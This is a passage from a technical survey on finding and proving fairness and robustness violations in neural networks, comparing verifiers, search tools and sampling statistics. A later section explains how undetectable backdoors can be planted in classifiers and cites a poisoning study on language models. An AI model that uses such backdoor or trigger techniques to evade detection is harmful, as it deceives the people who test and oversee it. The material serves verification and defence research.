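The dataset baseline is a fairer comparison, but it still gave a bound of only 15%, while the true value was 79%. More images of the same kind wouldn't have raised the bound to 79%. No image in the dataset had a confidence above 42% of the greatest possible, so none could have given a bound higher than that. The worst inputs lie outside the dataset, and VHAGaR can find them because it can change every pixel.

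The guarantee for rotation is also of limited use for real digits. It begins at 79% confidence, and the network classifies no image in the dataset with that much confidence, so the proof is correct but covers none of them. On average over all the tests, VHAGaR's upper bound was 0.9 times the highest confidence in the dataset, so many of its other guarantees cover at least a few real images.

### How much the attack contributes

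Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen also ran VHAGaR without the attack, and then without either the attack or the constraints linking the two copies. They report that the full version was 1.7 times as fast as the first of these and 78.6 times as fast as the second. The times below are in minutes, and the two columns on the right divide one time by another:

| Perturbation (neurons in the network) | Full version | No attack | No attack or links | Speed-up from links | Speed-up from attack |
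| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brightness, up to 1 (100) | 4.8 | 8.2 | 18.5 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| Brightness, up to 0.1 (100) | 9.2 | 18 | 34.6 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Brightness, up to 1 (550) | 44 | 53 | 91 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| Black square (550) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 180 | 200 or more | 1.0 |
| Altered patch (550) | 0.7 | 0.9 | 180 | 200 or more | 1.3 |
| Shifted image (550) | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.7 | 3.0 |

The links contribute more than the attack in four of the six cases. They help a great deal with the black square and the altered patch, probably because these perturbations leave most pixels unchanged, so many neurons have equal values in both copies. The plain solver ran out of time in these two cases, which also account for nearly all of the average speedup of 78.6. In the other four, the full version is between 2 and 5 times as fast as the plain solver.

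The attack mainly helps users who want an early answer. Without it, VHAGaR took 6.7 times as long on average to report its first useful lower bound, and that bound was lower. In the slowest case, brightness on the larger network, VHAGaR reached 36% of the greatest confidence after 0.7 minutes with the attack and 31% after 6.5 minutes without it. Both versions eventually reached 44%, and in all six cases the attack made no difference to the bounds after three hours.

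### Solver-generated seeds in HyFair

HyFair, a 2025 tool by Akash and colleagues, uses a solver to find seeds for a randomised search. It encodes two copies of the network as a mixed-integer program, with inputs that may differ only in the protected features. The solver maximises the difference between the two outputs. If the maximum is no more than 0.05, the network satisfies individual fairness with that tolerance. If the solver finds a larger difference, the randomised search starts from that violating pair.

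HyFair then tries to make the violation worse by counting the clearly distinct outcomes, or clusters, that one person could receive as their protected attributes change. A solver could in principle bound this number too, but proving that nobody receives more than *k* distinct outcomes takes *k* + 1 copies of the network. HyFair therefore leaves proofs to the two-copy program and looks for larger numbers of clusters by simulated annealing:

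1. Start from a pair that the solver found and count the clusters for that person.
2. Propose a candidate, usually the solver's latest solution and occasionally a random record from the data.
3. Accept the candidate if it has at least as many clusters. If it has *d* fewer, accept it with probability exp(−*d*/*T*), where *T* is a "temperature" that controls how willing the search is to accept worse candidates.
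4. Whenever the current person doesn't beat the best count so far, ask the solver for another pair.

With *T* = 2, for example, the search accepts a candidate with one fewer cluster about 61% of the time. The fresh pairs in the last step help the search leave flat areas, where small changes don't affect the count.

On one census network, four hours of this search found an average of 2,245 discriminatory inputs, but only about four of them reached the highest count, 19 clusters. A count found by search is a lower bound on the worst case. The upper bound is 20 clusters per person, because a tolerance of 0.05 divides the scores from 0 to 1 into 20 bins. The search reached 20 on six of the twelve census networks, so 20 is the exact worst case for those six and no further proof is needed.

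The annealing itself seems to add little. Akash and colleagues compared it with a random walk on 18 networks. The highest cluster count was the same on 11 networks, higher with annealing on 6 and higher with the random walk on 1, and the difference was never more than one cluster. Both versions call the solver for new pairs, so the experiment doesn't show how much the solver's seeds help.

### HyFair and Fairify

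Akash and colleagues also compared HyFair's solver stage with Fairify, an earlier fairness verifier that uses the satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver Z3. An SMT solver decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all hold at once. The test used 20 networks, 12 trained on census data and 8 on bank data. HyFair found more discriminatory inputs on 17 networks, and Fairify found none on 5. On the first census network, HyFair took half a second to find a pair and Fairify took 81.5 seconds. Akash and colleagues note that Fairify spends much of its time dividing up the input space and simplifying the network before solving.

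They also found that Z3's pairs tend to lie close together, while their own solver's pairs come from different regions, often on the border between fair and unfair areas. Their solver's pairs are therefore better seeds. But the comparison mostly measures how well the two tools find violations. To judge them as verifiers, we would also want to know how many networks, or parts of the input space, each could prove fair in a given time.

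Akash and colleagues write that they certified two of the bank networks, BM4 and BM7, as fair, so they left them out of the later search. But their table shows that Fairify found violating pairs in both, on average 0.6 per run in BM4 and 8.4 in BM7. If the two tools checked the same property over the same inputs, at least one of these results is wrong.

The tools may not have checked the same property. Fairify checks whether two outputs can break a stated condition, and Akash and colleagues give equality as an example. HyFair compares the largest difference with 0.05, a tolerance that they say follows Fairify. If another tool required equal outputs or equal decisions, a pair with scores of 0.49 and 0.51 could break its property and still satisfy HyFair's. HyFair's printed formula also takes the highest output of each copy, whichever class it belongs to. This makes no difference in a network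 with one output, but in a network with two, a refusal at 0.9 and an approval at 0.9 would count as identical.

A difference in tolerance would explain BM4 better than BM7. The people in Fairify's BM4 pairs received two distinct outcomes, and two scores in neighbouring bins can be almost equal. In BM7, the highest number of distinct outcomes averaged 5.2. If the bins are 0.05 wide, five distinct outcomes require two scores more than 0.15 apart, which is three times the tolerance that HyFair was supposed to have certified.

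The solver settings don't resolve this either. HyFair gave its solver 100 seconds and a convergence tolerance of 0.0001, again following Fairify. That tolerance is far too small to hide a difference of 0.15. A solver that times out without finding a pair has proved nothing, but a table of pairs found shows zero for both a timeout and a proof. Akash and colleagues, however, call these two results certificates. They remark that each solver searches in different places, which can explain why one misses pairs that the other finds, but a proof that no pair exists should hold wherever the other solver searches.

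None of this identifies the cause, but someone could narrow it down by running the two networks on Fairify's pairs, checking that each pair is admissible, and comparing the scores for its two inputs. A single difference above 0.05 would refute the certificate. If every difference is smaller, the two tools were checking different properties. Until someone does this, I wouldn't treat either network as proved fair.

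### Candidates that fail the replay

Exact solvers like the one in VHAGaR become too slow on larger networks. Verifiers that use safe overestimates are faster but can return spurious pairs. For example, the simple verifier for the loan network gave an upper bound of 5.5 by combining a score of 15.5, which needs savings of 10, with a score of −5.5, which needs savings of 0. No single value of *x* produces both scores.

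The verifiers that Fukuda and colleagues build on reduce this problem by tracking the difference between the two runs at each neuron, as well as the two values themselves. Let Δ be the difference between a ReLU's two inputs and Δ′ the difference between its two outputs. A ReLU never enlarges a difference or reverses its sign, so Δ′ always lies between 0 and Δ. If the verifier knows only that Δ is between *l* and *u*, with *l* negative and *u* positive, it replaces this rule with two straight lines:

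$$\frac{l\,(u-\Delta)}{u-l}\;\le\;\Delta'\;\le\;\frac{u\,(\Delta-l)}{u-l}$$

With *l* = −1 and *u* = 1, the lines allow Δ′ to be anything from −0.5 to 0.5 when Δ is 0. But equal inputs give equal outputs, so every value except 0 comes from the overestimate. Over many neurons, these errors can add up to a false violation.

SABRE, Fukuda and colleagues' 2026 tool, deals with such false alarms in a loop:

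1. Run the approximate verifier. If it proves the property, this problem is finished.
2. Otherwise, run the real network on the pair that the verifier returned. If the outputs differ by more than the property allows, report the violation and stop.
3. If the pair is spurious, choose a neuron and split the problem in two, one part where Δ is at least 0 and one where it is at most 0.
4. Repeat for both parts until none are left or time runs out.

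After a split, the verifier can use the exact rule. In the part where Δ is at least 0, Δ′ must lie between 0 and Δ, so equal inputs now give equal outputs. SABRE chooses the neuron by estimating how much each possible split would tighten the final bound. In a tiny example, splitting on a difference narrowed the output difference to between −0.067 and 0.15, while the usual method of splitting on whether a single neuron was on or off gave −0.15 to 0.15.

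SABRE remains incomplete because the sign of Δ doesn't determine Δ′. A ReLU's output rises by 1 when its input rises from 0 to 1, but doesn't change when its input rises from −1 to 0. Δ is 1 in both cases, so splitting on its sign can't separate them.

Fukuda and colleagues tested SABRE on 817 problems, with time limits from 7 minutes to 2 hours. RaVeN, the approximate verifier that SABRE runs first, alone solved 115, and splitting solved another 204. The remaining 498 (61%) were unsolved. The best way to split depended on the problem. On the CIFAR-10 network, with the two inputs at most 1/256 apart, on-off splits solved 16 problems and SABRE solved 5. When the limit was 3/256, on-off splits solved 4 and SABRE solved 8.

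A spurious pair is still useful as a starting point for a short gradient search. It lies where the verifier's estimate is loose or the network comes close to a violation, so the search may find a real violation. SABRE discards a pair once it fails the replay. Adding this search would take little time compared with another split.

### Repairing a network from generated pairs

A verifier's pairs can also serve as training data. SMiLE, whose basic idea dates from 2025, alternates between finding a violating pair and changing the network to remove the violation. The paper *SMiLE* extends the method to relational properties with an unusual architecture. The main part of the network computes a list of internal numbers. Two much simpler models compute a lower and an upper limit for each number, and a clipping step keeps the numbers within those limits. A linear layer then produces the output.

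Clipping keeps the network's internal numbers within limits, so a proof that covers every value within those limits also covers the real network, however complicated its main part is. The solver can therefore ignore the main part and look for two inputs and a set of internal numbers within the limits that together break the property. SMiLE repairs the network even when the pair it finds is spurious. Such repairs can't invalidate the final proof, but they can make the network more rigid than the property requires and so less accurate.

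SMiLE can use any violating pair for a repair, so it starts each solver run with a short time limit and stops at the first pair found. If the limit expires before the solver finds a pair or proves that none exists, SMiLE doubles the limit and continues. To finish with a guarantee, it needs at least one complete search that proves no violating pair remains. If the maximum time runs out first, the solver still provides an upper bound on the worst remaining violation.

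All the SMiLE models in the published experiments reached that proof, but on one task, recognising the digit zero among MNIST images, the guarantee left little useful accuracy beyond that of a constant answer. When pixels could change by up to 0.1, the SMiLE networks classified 95.87% of unaltered test images correctly, compared with 99.60% for an ordinary network. The share that was both correct and provably safe from such changes was 90.57%. About nine in ten MNIST digits aren't zeros, so a network that always answered "not zero" would score about 90% on both measures. With CROWN-IBP, a training method that enforces robustness only around the training images, 99.00% of test images were both correct and provably safe. SMiLE's guarantee is harder to achieve because it covers the whole input domain.

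The fairness guarantees limit how far the raw score can move when race changes. On the COMPAS data, the permitted change ranged from 0.2 to 1.0. With a limit of 1.0, one person could receive scores of −0.4 and 0.5, which correspond to probabilities of 40% and 62%. The network would then make different predictions for the same person depending on race, and its proof of fairness would still be correct.

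### An order of work

These tools suggest a sensible order for testing a network with limited time:

1. Run a cheap search for a few minutes from varied seeds, and replay the best pair on the deployed system. A tester who only wants to refute the property can stop once a pair is confirmed.
2. Run a sound verifier, with the confirmed pair as its lower bound. Let it split the domain into regions, and record for each region whether it found a proof, a violation or only an upper bound.
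3. Search again, but only in the unresolved regions, starting with the one that has the highest upper bound. Use the verifier's spurious pairs as some of the seeds.
4. Replay each new pair, and return to the verifier with any better lower bound.

The first step need not delay the second. VHAGaR runs its attack on graphics processors while ordinary processors prepare the mixed-integer program.

For the loan network, suppose the first search again stops at *x* = 4.9 with a violation of 0.2. The simple verifier, which bounds the two scores separately, then examines three ranges of savings:

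| Savings | Upper bound on the violation | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 4 | −1.5 | proved |
| 4 to 6 | 1.5 | unresolved beyond the known violation |
| 6 to 10 | −0.5 | proved |

Even this crude method rules out four fifths of the domain, so a second search only has to cover the range between 4 and 6, where it finds the violation of 0.5 at *x* = 5. If the verifier then splits the range at 5, its upper bound on both sides is 0.5, which matches the violation found, so the worst violation is exactly 0.5. If time had run out before this split, the tester could still have reported that the worst violation was between 0.5 and 1.5 and that it affected only applicants with savings between 4 and 6. The opposite direction of discrimination needs a separate run.

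## What a search that finds nothing shows

The verifier Fairify found a violating pair in GC4, a small credit network, which shows that the network discriminates by sex. Yet in one set of experiments, about 10,000 random checks of GC4 found no applicant whose decision depended on sex, and a solver-based search that started from 1,500 applicants found none either.

Huang and colleagues ran these tests while evaluating PyFair on 25 benchmark networks: 12 trained on census data (AC), 8 on bank data (BM) and 5 on German credit data (GC). Their results allow a comparison of random sampling, PyCT and Fairify. Random sampling draws 100 records in each of 100 rounds, gives each record a random new value of the protected attribute, and counts how often the decision changes. PyCT, the tool that PyFair extends, uses a solver to look for a violating pair around one applicant at a time. Fairify had a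 limit of 1,800 seconds per network.

| Networks | Number | Sampling | PyCT | Fairify |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AC1–3, AC5, AC6, AC8–10, BM5–7, GC1–3 | 14 | found | found | found |
| AC4, AC7, AC11, AC12, BM8 | 5 | found | found | nothing |
| BM1–4 | 4 | nothing | found | found |
| GC4 | 1 | nothing | nothing | found |
| GC5 | 1 | nothing | nothing | nothing |

PyCT found violating pairs in 23 networks and Fairify in 19. Sampling also found them in 19, but not the same 19, so sampling and Fairify together covered all 24 networks in which any method found a pair. PyCT succeeded on more networks than Fairify partly because some of its runs lasted many hours.

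BM1 to BM4 all had a sampled bias of 0%, but PyCT found a violating pair in BM2 after testing only 13 inputs. This is unlikely to be luck, since 10,000 sampled tests found none, so the two methods presumably differ in the records they start from or in how they choose the new age.

PyCT also found violating pairs in BM4 and BM7, the two bank networks that Akash and colleagues certified as fair. In BM7, the decision changed in 1.42% of checks even with random sampling. Applicants care about the decision, but the certificates limit differences in score, so these results don't refute them.

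### How PyFair explores paths

When a ReLU network processes an input, each ReLU is either on or off, and the final score is either above or below the threshold. Together these outcomes form a path, and each one is a condition on the input. PyFair explores the paths of the dual network, so one path covers the runs of both applicants:

1. Run the dual network on a starting triple of shared features and two protected values, and record the conditions along its path.
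2. For each condition, write a query that keeps the earlier conditions and reverses this one. Add the queries to a queue.
3. Give the next query to an SMT solver, together with the domain constraints. If it has no solution, no admissible input takes that path.
4. If the solver returns a solution, run the network on it. Report a violation if the two decisions differ. Otherwise, record the new path, add its queries to the queue and continue.

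PyFair's search on the small loan network can start in savings band 2, with *s* = 0 for one applicant and *s* = 1 for the other. The network refuses both, and the ReLU that depends on *s* is off in both copies. Turning it on for *s* = 0 requires 2*x* − 29 > 0, which is impossible with *x* at most 10. Turning it on for *s* = 1 requires 2*x* − 9 > 0, and the solver might return *x* = 8, where the network approves both applicants. PyFair then keeps 2*x* − 9 > 0 and reverses the approval for *s* = 0, which requires *x* − 5.5 ≤ 0. The only whole number that satisfies both conditions is 5, and band 5 is the violation. The score gap is flat below band 5, which stops a gradient search but doesn't affect the solver.

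In PyFair's result tables, "sat" marks a query that has a solution. This means only that some input can take the path, not that PyFair found a violation.

### When an empty queue is a proof

If the queue empties without a violation, PyFair has covered every possible path. Suppose the 5.5 in the loan network were 4.9. Starting from band 2, the solver finds only one other possible path, which covers bands 5 to 10, and the network approves both applicants in those bands. Every other query has no solution, so the network treats the two applicants alike in all eleven bands.

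Huang and colleagues prove that this reasoning holds in general if the encoding of the decision rule, the ReLUs and the input domain is exact and the solver's logic is sound and complete. For example, if the encoding of the original loan network leaves out band 5, PyFair will report a discriminatory network as proven fair.

Few runs complete a proof. A network with 50 ReLUs has 100 in its dual version, which allows up to 2¹⁰⁰ on-off patterns, or about 10³⁰. To test the proof method, Huang and colleagues took the five credit networks and cut every connection from age. The weights make it obvious that such a network ignores age, but PyFair proved it for only two of the five within 1,800 seconds, taking 40 seconds for one and 1,798 for the other. On the network made from GC5, the solver completed only three queries in half an hour.

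The failed search on GC4 proved a result for the 1,500 applicants it tested, but not for the whole network. PyCT made ten queries for each applicant, and none of the 15,000 had a solution. So, under PyCT's encoding, changing the sex of any of these applicants leaves the whole path unchanged, and Fairify's pair must involve an applicant outside this group.

PyFair also ran on GC4's dual network, with both age and sex protected. The solver reached 258 paths and ruled out 1,833, but found no violation in 1,841 seconds. A pair that differs only in sex is allowed here too, so if the two tools used the same domain, PyFair missed a violating pair that Fairify had found. PyFair's result table lists this run as "no witness found" rather than as a timeout, which a hurried reader could mistake for a proof that no violation exists, but the text correctly calls the result inconclusive.

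PyFair also found violating pairs in retrained networks, after four to seven hours each, but these pairs are less surprising. Retraining with ADF had lowered one census network's sampled bias from 9.33% to 2.61%, and retraining with two versions of EIDIG had lowered it to 1.00% and 1.24%. Even at 1.00%, sampling had already found violations in about one of every hundred checks. PyFair's pairs therefore add little here, and BM1 to BM4 are better evidence that a low sampled bias can be misleading.

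### The chance that every draw misses

Let *p* be the violation rate, the probability that one random draw reveals a violation. If *n* draws are independent, the probability that all of them miss is

$$P(\text{no hits}) = (1-p)^n$$

If one applicant in a million suffers discrimination (*p* = 10⁻⁶), a tester who draws 10,000 applicants (*n* = 10,000) has a 99% chance of finding no violation. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, the tester needs about 3 million draws.

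A run without hits still limits how large *p* can plausibly be. Setting the probability of no hits to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. If the true rate were above 3/*n*, fewer than 5% of such runs would find nothing. Statisticians therefore call 3/*n* an upper bound with 95% confidence. It doesn't mean that *p* has a 95% chance of being below 3/*n*, which also depends on what the tester believed beforehand.

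Ten thousand draws without a violation give an upper bound of 0.03% on the violation rate, but a large domain could still contain many violating inputs at that rate. *Causally Perturbed Fairness Testing* gives sizes from 9.2 million to 4.13 × 10¹⁵ possible inputs for its eight datasets. A rate of 0.03% would mean about 2,760 violating inputs in the smallest and about 1.2 trillion in the largest.

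Random sampling can't practically push the bound down to zero either. To rule out a violation rate of one in 9.2 million with 95% confidence, a tester would need about 27.6 million random draws. Checking all 9.2 million inputs once takes a third as many evaluations and gives a proof. Enumeration is therefore the better choice for a small domain and a fast network.

The bound also applies only to the distribution the draws came from. Huang and colleagues sampled from existing records, so for BM1 to BM4 their 10,000 checks bound the violation rate among people like the bank's customers, with ages changed at random. Many violating pairs could still exist elsewhere even if the rate in that group is below 0.03%, so the sampling and PyCT results don't contradict each other.

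### Adaptive searches don't earn this bound

Most of the searches in the earlier sections choose each test based on earlier ones, so their tests are not independent draws. In the loan network, a search that climbs the score gap from band 6 moves up to band 10, stays there, and finds no violation in 10,000 tests. Putting *n* = 10,000 into the formula gives a bound of 0.03%, but the violation covers one band in eleven, or 9% of the domain.

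*Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) makes the same point about ordinary programs. A fuzzer produces independent tests if it ignores feedback, but not if it follows a fitness function. The paper suggests borrowing a correction from ecology, the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, which weights each observation by the inverse of its chance of entering the sample. The estimator can correct a count of violations, but it doesn't help when a search finds none, because the weighted total is zero whatever the weights are.

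Even if a search adapts its tests to earlier results, the chance of missing every time is at most (1 − *p*)ⁿ, provided each test has at least a probability *p* of hitting a violation, whatever the earlier tests were. In software fuzzing, the probability of discovering a given error often rises during the run. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) analyses this case and proposes estimators that allow for it. In a search on a neural network, the probability can also fall to zero, as in the loan example.

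A tester can still get a valid bound by treating each seed as one trial. The seeds must be drawn independently, and the same procedure must run from each, with no information passing between runs. If 1,500 seeds produce no violations, then with 95% confidence at most 0.2% of such seeds lead this search to a violation. The 15,000 solver queries on GC4 don't reduce this bound to 0.02%, because the ten queries about each applicant count as only one trial.

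### Updating a belief after a failed search

What a tester should believe after a failed search depends on two other numbers. The prior π is the probability, before the search, that a violation exists. The detection power *d* is the probability that the search finds a violation if there is one. Bayes' rule then gives

$$P(\text{violation exists}\mid\text{nothing found})=\frac{\pi(1-d)}{\pi(1-d)+(1-\pi)}$$

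With π = 0.9 and *d* = 0.9, the numerator is 0.09 and the denominator is 0.19, so the probability falls to 0.47. If the search detects only 1% of violations, the probability stays at about 0.90.

| Detection power | After a failed search, from a prior of 0.9 | From a prior of 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 50% | 0.82 | 0.33 |
| 90% | 0.47 | 0.09 |
| 99% | 0.08 | 0.01 |

A prior probability of 0.9 that a violating pair exists is not too pessimistic for small tabular networks trained without a fairness constraint. In Huang and colleagues' benchmark, 24 of 25 networks have a known violating pair.

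Detection power also depends on how common the violations are, so a single number can't fully describe it. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 10% chance that no violations exist, a 45% chance that there are common ones, which the search would find 99% of the time, and a 45% chance that there are only rare ones, which it would find 1% of the time. After a failed search, these probabilities become about 18%, 1% and 81%. The search has almost ruled out common violations, but the probability that some violation exists has only fallen from 90% to 82%.

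A second failed search further lowers the probability that a violation exists only if it could have succeeded where the first failed. If that probability starts at 0.9, and two searches that each detect 90% of violations miss them for unrelated reasons, it falls to 0.08 after both fail. Repeating the same search with the same objective and seeds may not lower it at all.

### Why detection power is usually unknown

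In the loan network, a search can miss the violation because of the flat gradient below band 5, the wrong objective, seeds that all come from wealthy customers, or a budget of only three random draws, which miss band 5 about 75% of the time. In each case the search finds nothing. With only eleven bands, we can see which fault was responsible. In a network with a hundred inputs, the tester would need to know where the violations are to calculate the chance of finding them, and would then have no need to search.

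Benchmarks give only a rough estimate of a method's detection power. PyCT succeeded on 23 of the 24 networks with known pairs, or 96%, and sampling succeeded on 19, or 79%. But the 24 include only networks in which at least one method found a pair. GC5 might contain a violation that all three methods missed, in which case every method's power is lower than these estimates. The figures also come from small networks on familiar datasets and may not hold for larger networks.

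### Counterexamples planted to escape a search

A search's detection power can be practically zero even when a violation certainly exists. In *Testing Neural Network Verifiers*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2024) built networks with such violations for SoundnessBench. They tested local robustness, where one input of the pair is fixed. For each network, they chose ten inputs, picked a point near each one, and trained the network to misclassify that point.

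The training loss had two parts. The first rewarded the wrong class at the planted point, but only until that class led by 0.01, because a larger lead made the point easier to find. The second part ran PGD on the network in every epoch and trained the network to correctly classify whatever PGD found. It kept PGD's results from the last 300 epochs so that fixing one perturbation didn't bring back an older one.

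Zhou and colleagues then attacked the networks with 1,000 restarts of PGD, each with 5,000 steps, and with AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks. The attacks missed 206 of the 260 counterexamples planted in 26 networks, even though the inputs had only 10 to 75 numbers, far fewer than an ordinary image. Some verifiers also wrongly verified instances that had counterexamples. The 2023 version of Marabou did this for 90% to 100% of the planted instances on two vision transformers, and α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT did it on networks with average pooling.

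This doesn't show that violations are as hard to find in ordinary networks, because the training was designed to hide them. But developers can also hide violations by accident if they repeatedly retrain a network on the pairs ADF finds and then test it only with ADF.

### Violations that no efficient search can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) give a more extreme case, from cryptography, in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. In their example, a bank hires an outside company to train its loan classifier, and the company keeps a secret key. The company can use the key to tell any customer how to alter a few details of an application, such as the last digits of the requested amount, so that the bank approves the loan. A rejected application and its altered copy are then a pair of close inputs with different decisions.

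In their black-box setting, the bank can only submit inputs and read outputs. The company adds a hidden check for a digital signature, which only the holder of the key can produce. Without the key, finding even one input where the altered classifier differs from the original is computationally infeasible. In the white-box setting, the bank sees all the weights and the training data. Goldwasser and colleagues also hide backdoors in this setting, for two simple kinds of network, by tampering only with the random numbers used in training. Their proofs assume that certain problems, such as finding short vectors in lattices, are hard.

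Suppose a training method always produces a perfectly robust classifier, and no efficient algorithm can tell it apart from a backdoored version in which every input has a close neighbour in another class. If an efficient search could find such a pair in the backdoored classifier with reasonable probability, running it on an unknown classifier would reveal the backdoor, because the robust one contains no such pairs. Every efficient search must therefore almost always fail on the backdoored classifier, even though every input is part of a violating pair.

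The argument works only if the honest classifier has no violations, and real ones usually have many. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) points out that, in the 2022 lattice-based construction, anyone without the key can efficiently find adversarial examples at least as strong as the backdoor's. A backdoor can therefore be undetectable in a network whose violations are easy to find.

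Bogdanov and colleagues give a construction where the pairs themselves are hard to find. The property is that two different inputs must not produce almost the same output:

$$\text{for all } x \ne x':\quad \|M(x)-M(x')\| > \delta$$

A face-recognition system needs to produce clearly different outputs for different people. The network *M* takes whole-number inputs from a limited range. Its first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses *n* numbers into *m*, and its later layers don't stretch or shrink distances too much. The trainer can choose the matrix so that adding one secret vector *z* to any input hardly changes the output. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody else can efficiently find two different inputs whose outputs are anywhere near as close. An exhaustive search could find *z*, but it would take far too long.

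The backdoored networks are also statistically close to honest ones when *m* is much smaller than *n*, so even unlimited computing power would barely help in telling them apart. Honestly trained networks of this kind contain such pairs too, and a failed search on them is almost no evidence that the property holds.

Two other replies limit the threat but don't make a search that found nothing more informative. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who can influence a model only through the labels of its training data. Training must then learn the secret trigger rule from labelled examples. A defender with equally many examples can run the same training and recover the rule, so a rule that is too hard to recover is also too hard to install. In tests on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the attack and the recovery improved together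 when the secret rule was easy, and both stayed at chance when it was cryptographically hard. But the defender needs labelled examples of the trigger, which a tester whose search found nothing does not have.

The other reply removes a backdoor without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) runs the model on random inputs and combines the outputs, rather than running it directly on an input that an attacker may have chosen. If the correct function is linear, for example, its value at *x* equals its value at *x* + *u* minus its value at *u*, for any *u*. When *u* is chosen at random, an attacker who corrupted the model only at rare points probably didn't corrupt it at *x* + *u* or *u*. This works when the true labels are close to a linear function, a low-degree polynomial or one of a few other simple types of function, which is a strong assumption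 for loan decisions.

### Measuring detection power with planted violations

Planting violations can also make a failed search more informative. The tester copies the network, adds violations of known size, and gives the copies to someone who runs the search without knowing where the violations are. For example, in a network that scores loan applications, a few extra neurons could lower the scores of women within a narrow range of income and savings. The share of planted violations that the search finds is an estimate of its detection power. Zhou and colleagues cite earlier work in which Zimmermann and others planted counterexamples in this way to expose weak attacks.

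A small trial gives only a rough estimate of a search's power. If a search finds 18 of 20 planted violations, its estimated power is 90%, but the 95% lower confidence limit is 72%. If the prior probability that a violation exists is 0.9, a failed search lowers it to 0.47 if the power is 90%, but only to 0.72 if the power is 72%.

The main assumption is that real violations resemble the planted ones. A fault that a tester adds by hand may have a sharper edge or a larger effect than one produced by training. It helps to plant faults of several sizes and shapes and report the detection rate for each. Reporting that the search finds 95% of faults that affect one applicant in a thousand, and 10% of those that affect one in a million, is much more useful than reporting an average.

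Using several kinds of search helps if they fail on different networks, as sampling and Fairify did in the 25-network benchmark. Three gradient searches that start from the same records and maximize the same score gap would help much less.

### Estimating the worst case from near misses

A search that found no violation may still have recorded many pairs that came close. In *Fairness Testing through Extreme Value Theory*, Monjezi, Kreinovich and colleagues (2025) use such pairs to estimate how bad the worst case is. For each person, they measure how much the predicted probability of a good outcome changes when the protected attribute changes. They then fit the generalised extreme value distribution to roughly the 50 largest changes. Hu and colleagues' sampler uses the same family of curves. If the tail looks too heavy, they use a generative model to add further realistic people, for up to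 20 minutes.

The fitted curve gives a "return level", the largest change to expect in a given number of future cases. In one census network, the average change for black people was 0.03, but the return level was 0.42 for 1,000 cases and 0.47 for 2,000. A standard method for reducing bias improved the usual average measure from 0.05 to 0.02 but raised the 2,000-case return level to 0.81, which a test based only on averages would have missed.

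The method assumes that people are independent draws from one distribution and that its tail continues in the shape seen so far, which the fitted parameter ξ describes. A negative ξ implies a finite maximum, a value near zero allows extrapolation for a limited number of cases, and a clearly positive value gives no useful guarantee. Monjezi and colleagues count 76 of 80 fits as usable.

That count looks too high. Two of the usable fits have ξ = −141 and ξ = −347 with almost no spread, which suggests that the fitting broke down. For the census network, the theoretical maximum μ − σ/ξ is 0.28 + 0.08/0.08 = 1.28, but a change in probability can't exceed 1 anyway, so this bound adds no information. Monjezi and colleagues also acknowledge that the true tail is unknown. And a smooth curve fitted to ordinary values can't predict an isolated fault, such as a network that treats almost everyone alike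 but reverses its decision for one rare combination of features.

### Multi-level splitting

Multi-level splitting estimates probabilities that are far too small for plain sampling. *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* uses it to estimate what share of an input's neighbours receive a different class:

1. Draw 200 random neighbours and measure how close each is to changing class.
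2. Keep the closest 10%, and set a level that they have passed.
3. Copy and randomly move these until there are 200 again, rejecting any move that falls below the level.
4. Repeat until the level reaches an actual change of class.

Each round multiplies the estimated probability by 0.1, so ten rounds reach 10⁻¹⁰. With ten moves per neighbour in each round, this takes about 20,000 runs of the network. Plain sampling would need ten billion draws on average to get one hit.

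In a test on handwritten characters, plain sampling with 100,000 neighbours per character found no counterexamples at the rarest thresholds. Splitting estimated that about 12% of characters had a violation probability above 10⁻¹⁰, and about 24% had one above 10⁻¹⁵. To save time, the full method applies splitting to a few dozen characters and predicts the results for the rest by regression.

The paper places these estimates in a PAC ("probably approximately correct") framework. A PAC guarantee says that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the estimated share of non-robust inputs is within ε of the true share. Hoeffding's inequality gives a sufficient number of independent inputs:

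$$N \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

A sample of about 18,400 inputs gives an error of one percentage point at 95% confidence. The largest run used 800, which gives an error of about 4.8 points.

The formula accounts only for the randomness in which inputs are drawn. It assumes that each input is judged correctly, but both splitting and regression can misjudge an input. Splitting works well when the network's scores rise gradually towards the violation. If the violation is in an isolated region, the 200 neighbours may all follow rising scores somewhere else. The inputs also have to come from a realistic distribution, which here is a program that generates handwritten characters. Finally, the property is weaker because it tolerates violations below a chosen probability, so a network can pass even if there is a violating pair near every character.

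### Residual risk from software fuzzing

Software testers have a similar problem when a fuzzer stops finding bugs. *Dependency aware Residual Risk Analysis* (2026) defines residual risk as the probability that the next test reveals a bug. This can't exceed the probability that the next test covers new code, if undiscovered bugs lie only in code that no test has reached. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* shows how to estimate such a probability with a method that Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed while breaking the German navy's Enigma codes:

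$$\text{chance of something new} \approx \frac{\text{number of kinds seen exactly once}}{\text{number of tests}}$$

If 10,000 tests reach 500 different paths, and 20 of these were reached only once, the next test has about a 0.2% chance of reaching a new path.

In a neural network, a pair can reveal a new violation without following a new path. In the loan network, pairs follow only two on-off patterns, one for bands 0 to 4 and another for bands 5 to 10. Twelve random draws have about a 32% chance of missing band 5. If they do, both patterns will probably have come up several times, so the estimate is zero, but the next draw still has a 1 in 11 chance of revealing the violation.

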